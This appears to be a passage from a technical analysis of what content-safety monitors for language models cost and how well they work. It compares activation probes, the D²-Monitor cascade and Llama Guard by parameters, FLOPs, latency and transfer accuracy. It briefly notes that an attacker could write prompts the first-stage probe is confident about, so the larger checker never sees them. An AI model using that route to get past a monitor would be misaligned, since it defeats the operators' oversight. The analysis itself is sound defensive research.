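Llama-Guard-3-1B, the smallest LLM-based monitor in these comparisons, has 1.12 billion parameters, about 800 times as many.

### What the count is good for

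Anyone can calculate the polynomial probe's parameter count, 1,381,889, from its design. The count is the same on every computer, while measured delay depends on the GPU, the software, the number format and how many prompts the system processes at once. Researchers can also use parameter counts to match probes by size. Oldfield and colleagues compare their polynomial with an MLP probe that has 1,382,147 parameters, 258 more, so size can't explain a gap in F1 between the two.

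They chose parameter count because it doesn't depend on the implementation, but acknowledge that it is only a proxy for the computation needed to run a probe. It is a good proxy for their probes because each one takes a single averaged vector as input and uses each weight about once. The polynomial therefore needs about 1,382,500 multiply-add steps per prompt, almost exactly its number of weights.

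Two probes of the same size can run at different speeds. Oldfield and colleagues timed the polynomial against an early-exit MLP, a neural network that can give an answer after any of its layers. The MLP was faster at the smallest batch sizes. At medium and large batch sizes the two were about equally fast, and with 32-bit numbers the polynomial was faster. A busy chatbot service processes large batches, so the polynomial would run at least about as fast as the MLP there. An assistant on one person's laptop handles one prompt at a time, so the MLP would be the better choice.

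An exact parameter count is also unavailable when a monitor is a commercial LLM whose size is secret. Oldfield and colleagues list GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku at roughly 8 billion parameters each, based on press speculation, and o3-mini as unknown. For such monitors, the price per request is easier to find and more useful.

### The average number of weights in a cascade

A cascade doesn't use all of its weights on every prompt. D²-Monitor runs a linear probe on everything and calls a larger probe only for prompts on which the linear probe hesitates. Let $|\theta_{LP}|$ be the number of weights in the linear probe, $|\theta_g|$ the number in the larger one, and $\rho$ the share of prompts that the monitor escalates. A share $1-\rho$ of the prompts uses only the linear probe, and the rest use both, so the expected number of parameters per prompt is

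$$E[P] = (1-\rho)\,|\theta_{LP}| + \rho\,\bigl(|\theta_{LP}| + |\theta_g|\bigr) = |\theta_{LP}| + \rho\,|\theta_g|$$

Liu and colleagues report an E[P] of 0.26 million for D²-MLP, the version whose larger probe is an MLP, on WildGuardMix with LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Solving for the escalation share gives

$$\rho = \frac{0.26 - 0.004}{1.05} \approx 0.24$$

The larger probe therefore runs on about 24% of prompts. The share varies by about three percentage points between training runs.

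E[P] depends on the prompts that people send, unlike the number of weights in a probe. About 47% of WildGuardMix prompts are adversarial, but 81% of the prompts that D²-MLP escalated on this model were adversarial. Since the monitor escalated 24% of all prompts, it escalated roughly 42% of adversarial prompts and 9% of the others. Its E[P] would be about 0.44 million if every prompt were adversarial and about 0.10 million if none were.

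The reported figures also rise on unfamiliar datasets. For D²-MLP on the 8-billion-parameter models, the highest E[P] rises from 0.34 million within WildGuardMix to 0.68 million in the tests across datasets, which corresponds to escalating 64% of prompts instead of 32%. For D²-TimeAttn, which uses an attention probe as its second stage, the highest E[P] rises from 0.55 million to 0.93 million.

The routing settings may have contributed to the increase along with the different prompts, because Liu and colleagues chose new settings for each target dataset. From the settings that scored close to the best, they took those with the lowest E[P], so any settings that escalated fewer prompts must have scored too low to qualify. Measuring the escalation share on the new data with the old settings would show how much of the increase comes from the prompts alone.

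The saving also creates a vulnerability. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker could write prompts on which the linear probe is confident, and these would never reach the larger probe.

### Memory

Liu and colleagues call E[P] a proxy for the memory a monitor needs while it runs. But a server normally has to keep both probes loaded, because any prompt might be escalated. If each prompt independently has a 24% chance of escalation, 94% of ten-prompt batches will need the larger probe. The server therefore has to hold the weights for all 1.05 million parameters in memory, slightly more than for an MLP probe without a cascade.

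Activations use memory too. D²-Monitor may need the activations from any of the 32 denoising steps, the rounds in which a diffusion model fills in its reply. A simple implementation would store one averaged vector per step, or 131,072 numbers per prompt. With eight prompts in progress, the stored activations would use as much memory as the MLP probe's weights.

These parameter counts are all small next to the LLM's. At two bytes per parameter, the MLP probe takes up about 2 megabytes and LLaDA-8B-Instruct about 16 gigabytes. Liu and colleagues suggest that a low E[P] matters most on users' own devices, where resources are more limited. Even there, cutting the monitor from 1.05 million parameters to 0.26 million would save at most 0.01% of the memory the LLM's parameters take up.

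The difference between E[P] and storage matters more when the second stage is an LLM. If a linear probe sent 5.5% of prompts to Llama-Guard-3-1B, E[P] would be about 62 million, but the server would still store all 1.12 billion parameters, which take up more than 2 gigabytes.

### Computation and delay

A probe can use the same weights many times, so its parameter count alone doesn't show how much computation it needs. Liu and colleagues count each addition or multiplication as one FLOP, so a multiply-add is two. By this count, a linear probe of width 4,096 needs 8,192 FLOPs at one denoising step and 262,144 at all 32 steps, with the same weights. Oldfield and colleagues count a multiply-add as one FLOP, so FLOP figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

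The table gives figures for LLaDA-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix. The last column is the total time for all 1,725 test prompts.

| Monitor | Average weights per prompt | Million FLOPs per prompt | Delay after generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last step | 0.004M | 0.008 | 0.31 ms |
| Linear probe, vote over all steps | 0.004M | 0.26 | 0.42 ms |
| MLP, last step | 1.05M | 2.10 | 0.52 ms |
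| MLP, average of all steps | 1.05M | 2.23 | 1.94 ms |
| MLP, vote over all steps | 1.05M | 67.1 | 0.68 ms |
| Attention over steps | 1.59M | 35.7 | 33.34 ms |
| LSTM | 2.57M | 163 | 317.42 ms |
| D²-MLP | 0.26M | 0.68 | 0.56 ms |
| D²-TimeAttn | 0.22M | 5.10 | 7.69 ms |

D²-TimeAttn uses fewer weights per prompt than D²-MLP, but it needs more than seven times the computation and causes about 14 times the delay. Its attention probe applies many of its weights at every step from the first hesitation step to the last, while the MLP averages those steps first.

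FLOPs and delay can also rank monitors differently. The MLP that votes over all steps needs 30 times the computation of the one that averages them, yet its delay is shorter. Liu and colleagues measured delay from the point when the LLM had finished its reply and the software had extracted the activations. A voting probe can process the first 31 steps while the LLM is still working, so they timed only its last step. The delay column therefore shows how much longer a user would wait, not the monitor's total computation.

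The FLOP column leaves out the averaging of activations over tokens, which the system has to do at each step it uses before any of these probes can run. With replies of 128 tokens, averaging over the reply alone takes about 17 million additions for 32 steps, roughly 25 times the 0.68 million FLOPs listed for D²-MLP. Every monitor that reads all the steps needs this averaging, so those with low FLOP counts differ much less in total computation than the table suggests.

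The FLOP figures and E[P] also seem to be based on different escalation shares. For D²-MLP on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, 0.68 million FLOPs implies that the monitor escalates 19% to 20% of prompts, while E[P] implies 24%. On LLaDA-2.0-mini, the FLOP figure implies at least 26%, while E[P] implies only about 11%. The paper doesn't report the measured shares, so the cause of the mismatch is unclear.

These differences probably matter little to a company that runs the LLM. A common rule of thumb is that an LLM needs two FLOPs per parameter for each token. By that rule, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 65 trillion FLOPs to process 128 reply tokens at each of 32 steps. The LSTM, the most demanding probe in the table, adds about 1/400,000 of that. Its delay of 317 milliseconds is the total for 1,725 prompts, or less than 0.2 milliseconds per prompt.

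### Access, training and labels

Llama Guard needs only the text, but a probe needs the LLM's activations, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually can't access. A company that runs its own model has to change its software to extract them during normal use, and the delays above don't include the time this extraction takes.

The developer also has to train a new probe for each LLM. For D²-Monitor, which has about a million weights, this means running the LLM on WildGuardMix's roughly 86,800 training prompts and storing the activations from 32 steps for each prompt. If the activations have a width of 4,096, that is about 11 billion numbers, or 23 gigabytes at two bytes each.

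The developer also has to search for good training settings. Liu and colleagues list 30 combinations for the linear probe and 80 for the larger MLP probe. They choose the two together because the linear probe determines which examples the MLP trains on. Trying every pair would mean training 2,400 MLPs. Each is small enough to train quickly, but the developer has to repeat the search for each new LLM. Not every change requires a new search. D²-Monitor still beat the other probes, without retraining, when Liu and colleagues changed the reply length or the number of tokens that the LLM fills in per step.

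The cost of training a probe can rise even when its parameter count stays the same. Kramár and colleagues saw a 22-fold increase with long prompts because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. A chart of parameters against accuracy would show the same cost for attention probes trained with and without long prompts.

Parameter count also excludes the work of labelling data. D²-Monitor, for example, needed labels from each target dataset. If three annotators each labelled 500 prompts at one minute per prompt, the work would take 25 hours. Fine-tuning an LLM-based monitor requires labels too.

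Most of these costs don't grow with traffic, so they matter less to a service with a billion requests a month than to a small company.

### Cascades that end in an LLM

Monitoring requires substantial computation when an LLM checks the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token, compared with 8 billion for a single pass through the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. They assume a width of 4,096 for the 27B model, whereas Oldfield and colleagues use 5,376. With the larger width, the probe would need about 495,000 FLOPs per token, still less than 1/16,000 of the 4B model's figure.

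The ratio of parameters understates the gap in computation. Llama-Guard-3-1B has about 4,300 times as many weights as D²-MLP has on average, and it uses all of them for every token. For a 500-token input, including its instructions, it would need about 1.1 trillion FLOPs. That is tens of thousands of times the computation D²-MLP needs, even including the averaging of activations.

A cascade reduces this cost by calling the LLM less often. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per input and the second $c_2$, the average cost is

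$$C = c_1 + \rho\,c_2$$

This formula has the same form as E[P], but with computation in place of weights. It accurately describes two cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built. In the earlier one, both stages were LLMs. The first stage used about a third as much computation as the second and escalated about 10% of the traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computation needed to run the second stage on everything. Their production system replaced the first LLM with a linear probe that used almost no computation and escalated 5.5% of the traffic, for an average of about 0.055. The formula therefore predicts that the production system would use about an eighth as much computation as the earlier cascade, which matches the reduction they report.

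The next table shows their measured costs relative to an older pair of LLM-based classifiers, and the share of production traffic each system refused.

| System | Relative computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One LLM-based classifier on all exchanges | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two LLMs | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

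The production cascade uses by far the least compute, but two of the other systems refused less. It refused about 140 more exchanges per million than the cascade of two LLMs. The number of extra false alarms is unknown because the refusal rate includes harmful requests, so some of those refusals may have been correct. The probe produced only part of the 40-fold saving over the single classifier, since an updated second-stage classifier by itself cut compute to a third.

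The percentages in the table don't measure how much monitoring adds to the cost of running the chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an overhead of 23% for an earlier version of the system. If the older pair in the table also added about 23%, the production cascade would add roughly 0.8%.

Kramár and colleagues found similar savings with Gemini. Their selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as an LLM-based classifier. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. In one setting, their cascade passed 8% of prompts to the LLM. If all prompts were equally long, this would cost 8% as much as running the LLM on every prompt, but some prompts have over 900,000 tokens. An average per prompt, such as E[P], doesn't show whether the escalated prompts are the long ones.

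Poor transfer makes a cascade use more computation, because each false alarm in the first stage triggers a call to the LLM. At a threshold of 0.5, the linear probe that Oldfield and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix flagged about 17% of ToxicChat's prompts, and most of the flagged prompts were harmless. If it were the first stage of a cascade at that threshold, it would trigger LLM calls about three times as often as Anthropic's probe did. A developer could raise the threshold to save computation, but the cascade would then miss more harmful prompts.

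### Comparing costs on the target dataset

Liu and colleagues' chart of cost and performance measures performance by F1 within WildGuardMix. This can make a small monitor look almost as good as a large one, even if its F1 falls much more on unfamiliar data. All the monitors in the next table were trained on WildGuardMix, and the probes use LLaDA-8B-Instruct.

| Monitor | Average weights per prompt, WildGuardMix | F1, WildGuardMix | F1, ToxicChat |
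|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.004M | 87.6 | 67.8 |
| D²-MLP | 0.26M | 89.5 | 73.2 |
| MLP probe | 1.05M | 87.8 | 71.1 |
| Fine-tuned Llama Guard | 1,120M | 89.9 | 80.4 |

On WildGuardMix, D²-MLP scores only 0.4 points below Llama Guard with a tiny fraction of the weights, so Llama Guard doesn't seem worth the extra cost on that dataset. D²-MLP trails by 7.2 points on ToxicChat, where its E[P] may be as high as 0.68 million.

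Scores on the source dataset can also make extra weights look less useful than they are. The polynomial probe of Oldfield and colleagues has about 257 times as many weights as their linear probe. Its F1 is only 1.6 points higher than the linear probe's on the official test set of WildGuardMix, the source dataset, but 11.4 points higher on ToxicChat.

A fairer comparison would train all the monitors on the same source data and test them on the same target prompts, with equal access to target labels. It would measure the escalation share on those prompts too, and include the cost of mistakes. The published results for ToxicChat are enough for a rough version. The rates for D²-TimeAttn, the better version of D²-Monitor on this test, are estimates from its accuracy and macro-F1. Per 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, about 72 of which are toxic, the two monitors would do roughly this:

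| | D²-TimeAttn | Fine-tuned Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a separate LLM | 0 | 1,000 |
| Toxic prompts missed | 12 | 10 |
| False alarms | 82 | 58 |

Llama Guard makes 1,000 extra calls and avoids 24 false alarms. If the probe's computation is free and the two additional misses don't matter, Llama Guard is the cheaper monitor whenever handling one false alarm costs more than running about 42 calls. On a GPU that sustains 100 trillion FLOPs per second, 42 calls on texts of 500 tokens would take about half a second. If a person has to spend even 30 seconds on each false alarm, Llama Guard is easily cheaper. If the chatbot refuses and the user rephrases, which monitor is cheaper depends on how much money the company thinks it loses by annoying a user.

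This calculation probably favours D²-TimeAttn a little, because only its settings were chosen using ToxicChat labels. It also compares the monitors as alternatives, although a company could run both. If only the 142 prompts flagged by D²-TimeAttn went to Llama Guard, and the system blocked only those that both flagged, calls to Llama Guard would fall by 86% and the system would raise at most 58 false alarms. It would miss at least 12 toxic prompts, and as many as 22 if the two monitors missed different ones.
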